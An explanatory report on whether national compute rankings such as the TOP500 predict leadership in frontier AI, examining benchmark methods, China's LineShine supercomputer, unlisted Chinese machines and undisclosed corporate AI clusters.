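# Do national compute rankings predict leadership in frontier AI capability?

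## What is a national compute ranking, and what would it have to predict?

A national compute ranking orders countries by how much computing capacity they have. The best-known one comes from the TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest supercomputers whose owners submit a test result. Computer scientists in Germany and the United States started the list in 1993, mainly to get better statistics about their field, and have published a new edition every June and November since. The list ranks machines, but newspapers and governments also use it to compare countries. Associated Press' *For the first time since 2017, it's China, not the U.S* (2026) says people sometimes take the list for a measure of national technological prowess. More recently, analysts have ranked countries by estimates of how many of the world's AI chips each has.

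As of December 2026, China has the top-ranked supercomputer, but the strongest publicly available AI models are American. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, entered the TOP500 at No. 1 in June and kept that position in November. It is the first Chinese system to lead the list since 2017, according to TOP500 (2026). *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), an update from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, lists the top four models in mid-November as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

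In December 2025, the American machine El Capitan led the supercomputer ranking, and the United States also had the best models. Using the ranking to guess which country had the best models a year later gives the wrong answer. Two cases are too few to show whether the ranking predicts leadership, and much of the difficulty is saying what evidence would.

### Computing speed and precision

Computers store non-integer numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. Adding or multiplying two such numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. A machine's speed is the number of these operations it does per second, written FLOP/s. One exaflop/s is 10^18 FLOP/s, and LineShine reaches 2.198 exaflop/s on the TOP500's test.

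FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s measures a rate. AI researchers usually describe a model's training by the total work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in 2023) at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At LineShine's test speed, that much work would take roughly 111 days. No real training run keeps up a test speed for months, so this figure only illustrates the scale.

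It also hides a choice about precision, the number of bits used to store each number. A 64-bit number (FP64) carries about 16 significant decimal digits, and a 16-bit number (FP16) carries about three. Simulations of the weather or of nuclear explosions mostly need FP64 because they run through many steps, each starting from the result of the last, so small rounding errors can grow until they spoil the answer. AI work mostly uses 16 bits or fewer because training a neural network involves a huge number of small, approximate corrections, and an error in the fourth digit of one of them rarely matters. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and need smaller circuits, so a chip can process more of them per second.

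So a speed figure is incomplete without its precision. LineShine ranks first in FP64 but fourth on a companion test that allows lower precision, where El Capitan leads, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). At LineShine's speed on the companion test, the 111 days above would fall to about 31.

The difference comes from the chips. LineShine runs entirely on CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in any computer, while most AI work runs on GPUs, which have thousands of simple arithmetic units working in parallel. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) distinguishes the supercomputers that national laboratories and universities have long built to simulate physical systems, such as interacting atoms, from the very large AI clusters that cloud companies like Microsoft, Amazon and Google have built more recently. Most of these companies do not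 submit results to the TOP500.

The two families overlap. El Capitan's accelerator chips are also fast at low precision, and Microsoft's Eagle, No. 7 in June, is a cloud machine full of Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. Still, a country can be strong in one family and weak in the other, and a ranking based on the first may leave out almost all of the second.

### Three ways to rank a country

The simplest ranking orders countries by their fastest publicly shown machine. This is the version that makes headlines. It needs only one number per country, but a single purchase can overturn it. The table shows the first and last TOP500 list that each No. 1 machine headed, based on TOP500's own history of its leaders, with the 2026 lists added.

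| Lists headed | Machine | Country |
|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | CM-5 | United States |
| November 1993 | Numerical Wind Tunnel | Japan |
| June 1994 | Intel XP/S 140 Paragon | United States |
| November 1994 – November 1995 | Numerical Wind Tunnel | Japan |
| June 1996 | Hitachi SR2201 | Japan |
| November 1996 | CP-PACS | Japan |
| June 1997 – June 2000 | ASCI Red | United States |
| November 2000 – November 2001 | ASCI White | United States |
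| June 2002 – June 2004 | Earth Simulator | Japan |
| November 2004 – November 2007 | BlueGene/L | United States |
| June 2008 – June 2009 | Roadrunner | United States |
| November 2009 – June 2010 | Jaguar | United States |
| November 2010 | Tianhe-1A | China |
| June 2011 – November 2011 | K computer | Japan |
| June 2012 | Sequoia | United States |
| November 2012 | Titan | United States |
| June 2013 – November 2015 | Tianhe-2 | China |
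| June 2016 – November 2017 | Sunway TaihuLight | China |
| June 2018 – November 2019 | Summit | United States |
| June 2020 – November 2021 | Fugaku | Japan |
| June 2022 – June 2024 | Frontier | United States |
| November 2024 – November 2025 | El Capitan | United States |
| June 2026 – November 2026 (latest list) | LineShine | China |

Only three countries have ever held first place. Of the 68 lists so far, American machines topped 38, Japanese machines 17 and Chinese machines 13.

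A ranking by share of listed machines uses the whole list rather than only the fastest machine, and can compare either the number of systems or their total speed. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports 18 Chinese systems in November, seventh among countries and regions, against 163 American ones. By total speed, China is second with about 2.4 exaflop/s, of which LineShine supplies 2.2, while the United States has about 7.4. The same list therefore puts China first, second or seventh, depending on whether countries are ranked by fastest machine, total speed or number of systems, a choice that most news stories never mention.

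A single machine can also shift the sum of speeds considerably. All 500 machines together reached 18.74 exaflop/s in June, up from 14.99 six months earlier, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). LineShine makes up almost 12 per cent of that total, and its speed equals nearly three fifths of the half-year's growth.

A ranking by share of world AI compute counts chips instead of listed supercomputers. Analysts estimate how many AI chips each company has bought, convert the different models into a common unit (often the "H100-equivalent", which expresses a mixed stock as a number of H100s) and divide the total among countries. This method can include cloud companies' clusters because it doesn't rely on owners volunteering results. But the figure is an estimate, whereas a TOP500 entry is at least a timed run on a real machine. Analysts also have to decide which country each chip belongs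 to, and their decisions affect national shares. For example, chips that a Chinese company rents in a Malaysian data centre could count as Malaysian or Chinese.

The chip count seems most likely to be informative about AI models, since it measures the hardware developers use to make them. The flagship ranking seems least useful for this because it measures only one machine, at a precision AI mostly doesn't use.

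### What "leadership" could mean

"Leadership in frontier AI capability" sounds like one thing. It covers at least three, and a country can have one without the others.

The plainest sense of leadership is having the best model, and observing that requires giving models the same tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) builds its Intelligence Index from four equally weighted parts: knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. About 60 per cent of the index rests on tests with secret questions or answers, which keeps models from having seen them in training. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 62.

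Such an index ranks models fairly well on a given day. It shows the size of a lead much less reliably, because its tests keep changing. When the index switched to its current version in October, the gap between the top model and the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) went from 3 points to 12.

Measuring the lead in time avoids some of these problems. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) defines an open-weight model's lag at release as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched or beat its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, came out on November 4 with the same score as Claude Fable 5.1, which had been released 64 days earlier, so its lag was 64 days. By December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days, because the lag increases daily until a better open-weight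 model comes out. Both numbers are correct, so anyone comparing published lags should check whether each was measured at release or later.

The lag is also hard to measure because models arrive in jumps, so the follower's score may fall between those of two of the leader's models. Counting from the later, stronger model makes the lag too short, and counting from the earlier, weaker one makes it too long. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each side's models and compare the lines. Raschka's rule counts from the stronger model, so it probably understates the lag. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

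Which country leads in AI can depend on the type of model. In these figures, the leading Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the leading American one, Amazon Ergo. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper, open alternative. If that is right, a country could have the best model overall and still lose users to another country's free model.

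The remaining meaning is the ability to run models at scale. A country could have the best model but too few chips to let many people use it. The strongest models are expensive to run. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.2 took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on its index, so a million such tasks a day would cost over $26 million. But the cost of a given level of ability falls quickly. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matches the company's earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15 per cent of the cost per task.

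To measure this kind of leadership, one would want to know how many users the models have, how much text or code they produce each day, and whether companies are rationing access. Companies publish such figures irregularly and in whatever form they choose, so scale is the hardest of the three to compare across countries, even though it is where the number of chips should matter most directly.

### The test a predictor has to pass

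If a national compute ranking predicts AI leadership, countries that rank high this year should tend to lead in capability later, after enough time to build the models. The timing matters because a capability lead can easily raise a country's ranking. A company with a popular model earns money and buys more chips, and its country then climbs the ranking because it was already ahead.

The pattern also has to hold across several countries, not just the United States and China, because almost any difference between those two will seem to explain the difference in their models. Germany has the fifth-fastest listed machine, Italy the sixth and Japan the ninth. If rank helps predict AI capability, it should help put these countries in order too.

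The ranking also has to add information beyond wealth and talent, because rich countries both buy fast computers and hire good researchers. The blog post *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* roughly corrects for wealth by dividing a country's share of the TOP500's total speed by its share of world GDP. A ratio of 2 means that a country has twice as much listed speed as its wealth would suggest. But the ratio is only as reliable as the list. LineShine raised China's share of listed speed by more than ten percentage points in one edition, while China's share of world GDP can hardly have changed.

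Written as an equation, the full test looks like this:

L(i, t + k) = a + b·R(i, t) + c·W(i, t) + d·T(i, t) + error

Here L is the capability lead of country i k months after date t, R is its place in the ranking (scored so that higher is better), W is its wealth, and T is its stock of AI talent. The ranking predicts leadership if b stays clearly above zero when the equation includes W and T.

By Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. A forecaster who ignored all rankings and predicted the United States each year would have been right every time, so no ranking can do better at naming the country with the best model until that country changes. The length of the US lead is a more useful thing to predict because it has varied. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by between four and 14 months over the same period. A ranking would be useful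 if it could predict when that gap would widen or narrow.

Even if a ranking predicted leadership, we would still not know why. Compute might be a cause, since more chips allow more experiments and larger training runs. In that case, losing chips would shrink a country's lead. Export controls on chips are the closest thing to a real experiment on this.

A national compute ranking might also track AI leadership without the computing power it measures causing that leadership, because money and good engineers could produce both. The American government, for example, uses El Capitan to maintain its nuclear weapons, and this work is not thought to improve ChatGPT. Such a ranking could still help with forecasting, but it would be a poor guide to policy, because a minister could buy the world's fastest supercomputer and see no change in the country's AI models.

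Finally, a ranking can serve mainly as publicity. People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026) presents the second No. 1 finish as proof that Chinese supercomputing is at the leading edge. The experts Reuters interviewed thought the result might show Beijing's wish to look self-sufficient in computing more than its standing in AI. One of them, Addison Snell of the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, was surprised that China had submitted the machine, but not that it was the fastest on the list.

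LineShine's listed speed is accurate, but when a machine appears on the list depends on when someone wants it to be seen. Reuters reports that Chinese submissions stopped in 2023. As old entries dropped off without new ones to replace them, the number of Chinese machines on the list fell from 134 in June 2023 to 40 in November 2025. A reader who trusted the count would have concluded that China was in steep decline.

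## What does the TOP500 test, and how close is that to AI work?

LineShine ranks first on the TOP500 because of a run of about four and a half hours in which it solved one enormous system of equations. The test, High Performance Linpack (HPL), grew out of Linpack, a software package for solving equations. An appendix to the package's 1979 user's guide listed how long 23 computers took to solve a problem with 100 unknowns, so that readers could estimate how long their own problems would take. Nobody planned the benchmark as a world ranking, and TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as "in some sense, an accident".

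### How HPL works

HPL solves Ax = b for x, a column of n unknowns, where A is an n × n table of known numbers and b is a column of n known numbers. With n = 2, this is the school exercise of finding two unknowns from two equations. HPL fills A with random numbers, so A is "dense", meaning that practically every equation involves every unknown.

The people running the test choose n. HPL runs fastest on problems that nearly fill the machine's memory, and the usual advice is to use about 80 per cent of it. Jack Dongarra, who introduced the benchmark and helps to compile the TOP500, gives LineShine's n as 37,647,359 in his *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026). At eight bytes per number, the table takes up about 11.3 of the machine's 13 petabytes of memory.

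The program then factorises A, which means finding two triangular tables, L and U, that multiply together to give A. In a triangular system, the last equation has only one unknown. Solving it leaves only one unknown in the equation above, and so on up to the top. According to Netlib's *HPL Algorithm*, HPL finds L and U one narrow strip of columns at a time. It factorises a strip, sends the result to the other processors, uses it to update everything to the right, and moves on to the next strip. The updates are matrix multiplications, and they make up nearly all the computation.

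Factorising takes about (2/3)n³ operations and solving for x takes about 2n² more, according to *The LINPACK Benchmark*, a paper by Dongarra, Piotr Luszczek and Antoine Petitet. For LineShine's n, factorising takes 3.56 × 10^22 FLOP. The machine could solve for x in about a thousandth of a second at its HPL speed. The program then generates A and b again, puts its solution back into the equations and measures the error. A run counts only if the error is small enough.

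The score is the number of operations divided by the time taken:

Rmax = ((2/3)n³ + 2n²) / time

LineShine's Rmax of 2.198 exaflop/s therefore implies a run of roughly 16,200 seconds.

The operation count comes from the formula rather than from counting what the machine did, so an algorithm that solved the equations with fewer operations would get credit for work it had skipped. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* prevents this by requiring the standard method and excluding shortcuts such as Strassen's, which multiplies matrices with fewer operations. It also excludes solving the problem at low precision and correcting the answer afterwards.

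Each list entry also has a theoretical peak, Rpeak, calculated from the hardware's specifications. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores (processing units on its chips). Each runs at 1.55 billion clock cycles per second and does up to 128 FP64 operations per cycle. Multiplying these gives 2.736 exaflop/s, so the HPL run reached 80 per cent of peak.

The American machine El Capitan has the higher theoretical peak (Rpeak), 2.821 exaflop/s in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), but its HPL run reached only 64 per cent of that peak. If the list ranked machines by Rpeak, El Capitan would be first.

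### Why slow memory hardly affects the score

Matrix multiplication does a lot of arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 blocks and adding the result to a third involves 3 million numbers and 2 billion operations, or more than 600 operations per number. A processor can therefore load a block into its small, fast memory and compute on it for a long time before it needs more data. For n × n matrices, the data that processors exchange over the network grows roughly with n², while the arithmetic grows with n³, so communication takes up a smaller share of a larger problem.

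LineShine reached 80 per cent of peak even though only about an eighth of the 11.3-petabyte table could be in fast memory at any moment. Each of its processors has 32 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the chip and delivers about 4 terabytes per second, and 256 GB of ordinary DDR memory. *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026) gives a DDR speed of 120 gigabytes per second for each half of the processor, about 17 times slower than the HBM. All the HBM in the machine adds up to about 1.5 petabytes.

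The editors of the TOP500 accept this criticism. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, write that Linpack mainly stresses the arithmetic speed of each core, then the network, and is "very insensitive to memory performance". HPL depended on the network enough to push loosely connected groups of computers down the ranking, which the editors wanted because such groups were of little use for most science.

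Most scientific simulations place much heavier demands on memory. They usually divide space into a three-dimensional grid in which each point directly affects only its neighbours. The resulting table of numbers is sparse, meaning that almost all of its entries are zero. Dongarra (2026), in *Growing Up at Argonne National Laboratory*, says today's top machines simulate climate, combustion, nuclear reactors and supernovae, among other subjects. He argues that Linpack speed no longer correlates strongly with the speed of real applications, and that designing a machine to do well on it can lead to the wrong choices. Arithmetic was the main constraint on computing when Linpack began, but now the main constraint is moving data.

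### HPCG: a stand-in for simulation

High Performance Conjugate Gradients, or HPCG, also solves Ax = b in FP64, but with a sparse A. Each row has at most 27 non-zero entries, one for a grid point and one for each of its neighbours. The program starts with a guess for x, measures how far off it is, adjusts it and repeats.

The program does one multiplication and one addition for each entry it fetches, so memory speed largely determines the score. An entry takes up about 12 bytes, eight for the number and four for its position in the table. Each of LineShine's 22,680 nodes, or two-processor servers, can read about 8 terabytes per second from HBM, enough for about 1.3 trillion operations per second. Ignoring other delays, the whole machine could reach roughly 30 petaflop/s, about 1 per cent of its peak. Its actual score was 22.00 petaflop/s.

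### HPL-MxP: a stand-in for AI

HPL-MxP (the last letters stand for "mixed precision") solves a dense system like HPL's, using the low-precision method that HPL's rules forbid:

1. Copy A into 16-bit numbers.
2. Factorise the copy, which takes about (2/3)n³ cheap 16-bit operations.
3. Use L and U to find an approximate x.
4. Calculate the remaining error, r = b − Ax, in FP64 with the original A.
5. Use L and U again to find a correction, add it to x, and repeat from step 4 until the answer is about as accurate as a full FP64 solution.

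Each correction takes only about n² operations, so nearly all the work uses 16-bit arithmetic. The score is still (2/3)n³ divided by the time. The more a chip speeds up at low precision, the further its HPL-MxP score rises above its HPL score.

This is the closest of the three tests to AI because training a neural network also consists mostly of low-precision matrix multiplication. HPL uses dense matrices like those in AI, but its arithmetic is FP64, which simulations need.

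### How the ranking changes

The table compares the five machines above one exaflop/s with Japan's Fugaku, the former leader. The top ten did not change between June and November 2026, so the HPL scores are the same on both lists. The HPL-MxP scores are from June.

| Machine | Country | Peak (exaflop/s) | HPL (exaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2.736 | 2.198 (80% of peak) | 22.00 (1.0% of HPL) | 7.92 (3.6 × HPL) |
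| El Capitan | United States | 2.821 | 1.809 (64%) | 17.41 (1.0%) | 16.7 (9.2 ×) |
| Frontier | United States | 2.056 | 1.353 (66%) | 14.05 (1.0%) | 11.4 (8.4 ×) |
| Aurora | United States | 1.980 | 1.012 (51%) | 5.61 (0.6%) | 11.6 (11.5 ×) |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.226 | 1.000 (82%) | none submitted | 7.92 (7.9 ×) |
| Fugaku | Japan | 0.537 | 0.442 (82%) | 16.00 (3.6%) | 2.0 (4.5 ×) |

HPCG ranks LineShine and El Capitan in the same order as HPL, and both run at about 1 per cent of their HPL speed. The order changes further down the list. Fugaku is ninth on HPL, with a fifth of LineShine's speed, but TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) ranks it third, with almost three quarters of LineShine's score. Aurora drops from fourth on HPL to sixth on HPCG.

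On HPL-MxP, El Capitan is more than twice as fast as LineShine, which falls to fourth. The three American machines in the table total 39.7 exaflop/s, five times LineShine's score. JUPITER Booster has less than half of LineShine's speed on HPL but trails it by less than 0.01% on HPL-MxP. CHIE-4, a SoftBank machine in Japan built with Nvidia's B200 AI chips, runs 24.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on HPL and climbs from 21st to seventh.

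Anyone using the TOP500's own data to guess at AI capacity would therefore do better to start from HPL-MxP than from HPL.

### How LineShine's chips differ from AI chips

LineShine has no GPUs. Each node has two LX2 processors, and each LX2 has 304 cores based on designs from the British company Arm. The Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, which built LineShine, has not disclosed who developed the chip. The consultancy Jon Peddie Research has called it "Huawei's LX2", according to ITPro. A Chinese network called LingQi connects the nodes at 1.6 terabits per second each, according to *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026). *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on simulating the brain with LineShine, reports that the network interfaces sit inside the processor package and can read both kinds of memory directly.

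The design is less conventional than "CPU-only" suggests, because each LX2 core contains a matrix unit, a circuit specialised for matrix multiplication, the operation that dominates both HPL and AI. In one clock cycle, the unit can multiply every number in one list of eight FP64 numbers by every number in another, and add the 64 products to a running table. Those 64 multiplications and 64 additions are the 128 operations per cycle in the peak calculation. A GPU also gets much of its speed from such circuits, but it is usually a separate chip working alongside a CPU.

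The LX2's matrix units have about four times the peak speed of its ordinary vector units, according to *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU*. Software that cannot arrange its work as matrix multiplication can therefore reach at most about a quarter of the advertised speed, even if memory never slows it down. Domke, Vatai and colleagues (2020), in *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing*, thought that deep learning justified commercial investment in matrix units, but questioned how much other scientific computing would gain. Dongarra reports that LineShine's software developers have partly worked around the limit by recasting other kinds of calculation as matrix operations, and have used more than 40 per cent of the matrix units' capacity.

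LineShine's LX2 chips differ from AI chips mainly in that they gain less speed from lower precision. An LX2 reaches 60.3 teraflop/s (trillion operations per second) in FP64 and 241.2 in FP16, four times as many. An Nvidia H100 reaches 67 in FP64 and 990 in FP16, nearly 15 times as many, according to 2025 slides by Dongarra. An LX2 is therefore almost as fast as an H100 in FP64 but only about a quarter as fast in FP16.

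LineShine's FP16 peak is about 10.9 exaflop/s, equal to that of 11,000 H100s. The same slides describe Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's xAI used to train its Grok models, as 1,500 racks of 64 H100s. Those 96,000 chips have an FP16 peak of about 95 exaflop/s, nearly nine times LineShine's. Both figures are theoretical peaks, but the gap is far too large for a difference in efficiency to close.

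### What AI training needs from a machine

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a table of learned numbers, called weights, by a table of inputs. To train the network, the chips run a batch of examples forward through the layers, compare the output with the right answer, and work backwards to find how each weight should change. They then update the weights and start on the next batch. Fast low-precision matrix multiplication therefore matters most, and HPL-MxP tests that part fairly well.

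Large models also do not fit on one chip. Thousands of chips have to share the work and exchange results at every step, so slow links between them leave chips idle. Chips also communicate during HPL and HPL-MxP, but a run lasts hours, while training a frontier model takes weeks or months. No TOP500 test measures whether a cluster can keep working that long as parts fail.

Memory capacity and bandwidth both matter. An LX2 has 32 GB of HBM, while each B200 in CHIE-4 has 180 GB, so a large model has to be spread over more LX2s or spill into slow DDR. Bandwidth matters especially when people use a finished model, because the chip has to read most of the model's weights again for each new word or part of a word in an answer, and does little arithmetic on each weight. In this respect, answering one user resembles HPCG more than HPL, although companies can use each read of the weights for many users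 by answering them at once.

An LX2 has half the memory bandwidth of a B200 (4 terabytes per second versus 8) but only about a ninth of its FP16 speed. LineShine would therefore look much better in a ranking by memory bandwidth than in one by FP16 speed, but neither ranking would settle how good it is for AI.

People do use LineShine to train AI models. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a companion to *CerebroSim*, describes using PyTorch, the standard AI software, to train models that predict the forces between atoms. Tom's Hardware reports that another AI training project on LineShine reached 1.54 exaflop/s, about a fifth of the machine's HPL-MxP score, though the two figures may reflect different mixes of precision. The developers had to redesign much of the software to keep the matrix units busy and to move data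 between fast and slow memory. These are scientific models, and training them does not show that LineShine could produce a rival to Claude or GPT at a reasonable cost.

The gap between HPL and AI is also widening because Nvidia designs its chips mainly for AI. According to Dongarra's figures, peak FP64 speed fell from 67 teraflop/s on the H200 to 40 on the B200 and 33 on the new Rubin chip. Over the same generations, FP16 speed rose from 989 to 2,250 and then 4,000. A company that replaced its H200s with the same number of Rubins could see its HPL score halve while its FP16 capacity quadrupled. *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* (2026), an essay on scientific computing, calls this shift a serious concern for researchers whose simulations depend on 64-bit arithmetic.

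### Why the list still uses HPL

Despite these weaknesses, the editors have good reasons to keep HPL. Testers can increase n to suit a larger machine, so the same test works on computers of very different sizes. The first list's No. 1 reached 59.7 gigaflop/s in 1993, and LineShine is about 37 million times faster. No other supercomputer test has such a long and consistent record. When the editors chose Linpack, the main alternative was a set of programs that looked more like real applications, but it had results for at most 40 per cent of the systems they wanted to rank.

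An HPL score is also hard to fake because it requires a working machine and a correct solution, whereas a manufacturer can announce any peak speed. TOP500's *About* says that many new systems were too unstable to finish the test, so the editors see it as a first check on reliability as well as speed.

Whether HPL tracks useful science is harder to establish. Strohmaier and colleagues compared the list's leaders with winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for outstanding scientific applications of supercomputers. From 1993 to 2014, the winning applications ran on average at half the HPL speed of the year's No. 1 machine, and the correlation between the two series was 0.99. However, both series grew by almost 90 per cent a year, and any two series growing so fast at similar rates will correlate closely. The comparison supports using HPL to follow progress over decades, but it is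 weak evidence of which of two machines in the same year is better for science.

Individual applications can also run at far below half of peak speed. According to Dongarra, the brain simulation in *CerebroSim* modelled 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them at 24.44 petaflop/s. It used 18,432 of LineShine's nodes and ran at about 1.1 per cent of their peak speed, close to what one would expect from HPCG.

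The TOP500's editors never meant Linpack to represent real applications, and they complain that politicians treat a machine's rank as if it applied to everything the machine does. But they plan to keep a single test, partly because it is the easiest way to stir up competition between manufacturers, research sites and countries.

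## Which powerful machines are missing from the list, and why?

The TOP500 ranks only machines whose owners run the HPL benchmark and submit the score, so a powerful machine is missing if its owner doesn't submit one. Fortune (2026) calls the top five the only publicly verified exascale computers in the world, meaning machines that reach at least one exaflop/s. At least two unlisted Chinese machines have probably passed that speed without public verification, and the largest American AI clusters probably could pass it if their owners ran the test.

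### China's unlisted machines

The Chinese supercomputers OceanLight and Tianhe-3 have never appeared on the TOP500 and became known through papers entered for the Gordon Bell Prize, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. OceanLight's predecessor, Sunway TaihuLight, led the list in 2016 and 2017, and Tianhe-3's predecessor, Tianhe-2, led it before that. Dongarra said in 2022 that the organisers knew the newer machines existed but had received no benchmark runs, according to South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*.

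The most specific figures come from one anonymous source. The supercomputing trade publication The Next Platform reported in *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* (2021) that OceanLight reached 1.05 exaflop/s on HPL in March 2021 and that Tianhe-3 did about as well that month. Japan's Fugaku led the list at the time with 0.442 exaflop/s. If the account is right and China had submitted either machine, China would have led 15 lists by now instead of 13, and Japan 15 instead of 17.

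These numbers are uncertain. The South China Morning Post described the machines as prototypes more than a year after the reported runs. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, says Tianhe-3 was unveiled in December 2023 and upgraded in 2025, but the technical details of the upgrade are not public. Estimates of peak performance have also risen, from 1.3 exaflop/s for both machines in the 2021 article to 1.5 for OceanLight and 2.05 for Tianhe-3 in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing* (Morgan, 2026). If Tianhe-3 has the higher peak and, like LineShine, reaches 80 per cent of it on HPL, it would score about 1.6 exaflop/s, enough to beat Frontier and lead the June 2024 list.

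There may be more such machines. Hyperion Research, a market research firm, counted four Chinese exascale systems in operation in 2024 and a fifth on the way, according to The Next Platform's *To Exascale And (Maybe) Beyond!* The article's guess for the combined peak of all five was well above 10 exaflop/s, close to the 12.5 exaflop/s of all the machines on the June 2024 list. This looks generous, because OceanLight and Tianhe-3 account for only about 3.6 exaflop/s. The other three would need to average more than 2 exaflop/s each, making them at least as fast as either of the two that outsiders know something about.

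If the reports are roughly right, China had the world's fastest scientific computer in 2021 and perhaps again in early 2024. The United States produced every frontier AI model from 2023 on. Adding the missing Chinese machines would therefore make the flagship ranking an even worse guide to AI leadership.

### Why China stopped submitting

Sources disagree even about when China stopped taking part in the list. insideHPC (2025) says 2017, Tom's Hardware around 2021 and Reuters 2023. These dates are compatible if China withdrew in stages. Before LineShine, the last new Chinese machine to lead the list entered it in 2016. The national centres withheld their exascale machines in 2021, and other owners kept submitting ordinary systems for a while. In June 2022 China still had 173 machines on the list, compared with 126 for the United States, even though China's two fastest were missing.

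Many of the machines that inflate such counts are used for little science. Morgan excludes from his analysis a large group of machines that he says do no real high-performance computing. They belong to cloud and telecoms companies, mostly Chinese.

Most observers attribute the withdrawal to fear of American sanctions. In April 2021, a month after the reported HPL runs, the US government added both machines' chip designers and host centres to its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to listed organisations. An anonymous Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post that submissions stopped because of "trade frictions". Dongarra has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they weren't allowed to submit. China's own list of its 100 fastest supercomputers also leaves out the exascale machines, and its 2024 edition contained no new systems, according to Tom's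 Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*.

Washington could have seen the withheld scores as easily on a Chinese list as on a German-American one, so their omission from the domestic list fits the sanctions explanation. The timing fits less well. The United States had already sanctioned these centres by June 2021, when the first list after the runs came out, and a high score could hardly have got them sanctioned again. Withholding the scores might still have protected suppliers and chip factories that the US government had not yet named.

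General secrecy is a weaker explanation. Scientists who used OceanLight published its core count and a 16-bit speed of 4.4 exaflop/s, which a centre trying to hide the machine would hardly have allowed. China withheld the official score but let the machine's existence be known. The 2021 article suggests a more cynical motive. Frontier was about to appear with an expected score of around 1.3 exaflop/s, and a leak let China take credit for reaching exascale first without publishing a number that the Americans would soon beat. The article's only evidence for this is the timing.

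### Why LineShine came back

Snell and other experts told Reuters in June 2026 that China wanted recognition for its chip design. Jimmy Goodrich, a senior fellow at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, thinks China hopes to convince the world that export controls are useless, and hopes people will overlook the details. Tom's Hardware adds that disclosing the machine carried little risk, because it contains no Western parts for Washington to cut off and its builders reportedly used no public money.

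Home-made chips cannot fully explain why LineShine is listed, because OceanLight and Tianhe-3 also run on Chinese processors and are still missing. No other big Chinese system joined the list in November (TOP500, 2026). A simpler difference is that LineShine ranks first. OceanLight's reported score would now put it fourth, behind LineShine and two American machines, and would attract little attention. But the same score would have ranked first in 2021, and China did not submit it. China's wish for recognition must therefore have grown since then, or its fear of sanctions must have shrunk.

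LineShine's builders have not named the processor's maker or the factory, the two facts that would be most useful to anyone drafting new sanctions.

Smaller entries give the recognition theory some support. *TOP500新增28套超算* (半导体产业纵横, 2026) reports that the machines new to the November list include one with a CPU from Hygon and one with a GPU from MetaX, both Chinese chip designers. The two firms sell chips, though, so they may simply want customers.

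### The clusters that companies don't submit

Most hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, also stay off the list. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) tried to fill the gap by collecting public information on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and 2025. They calculated each machine's speed by adding up the advertised peak speeds of its chips.

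The largest machine Pilz and colleagues found was xAI's Colossus. As of March 2025 it had 200,000 Nvidia chips, about twice the number in Dongarra's slides, which seem to describe an earlier stage. They estimate that the hardware cost $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American households. Its 16-bit peak was 200 exaflop/s. El Capitan, the fastest publicly owned machine and No. 1 on the TOP500 at the time, reached 22 per cent of that. LineShine, with a 16-bit peak of about 10.9 exaflop/s, would reach roughly 5 per cent.

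Colossus would probably beat the scientific machines even on the TOP500's own test, HPL, which should favour them because it uses FP64. Its 200,000 H100s and H200s each have an FP64 peak of 67 teraflop/s, or 13.4 exaflop/s in total. To beat LineShine's HPL score, Colossus would need to reach only about 17 per cent of that peak. Aurora, the least efficient of the listed exascale machines, reaches 51 per cent. It is uncertain whether all the chips could work on a single HPL problem, because the test needs a fast network across the entire machine, but Colossus could be much less efficient than Aurora and still beat LineShine.

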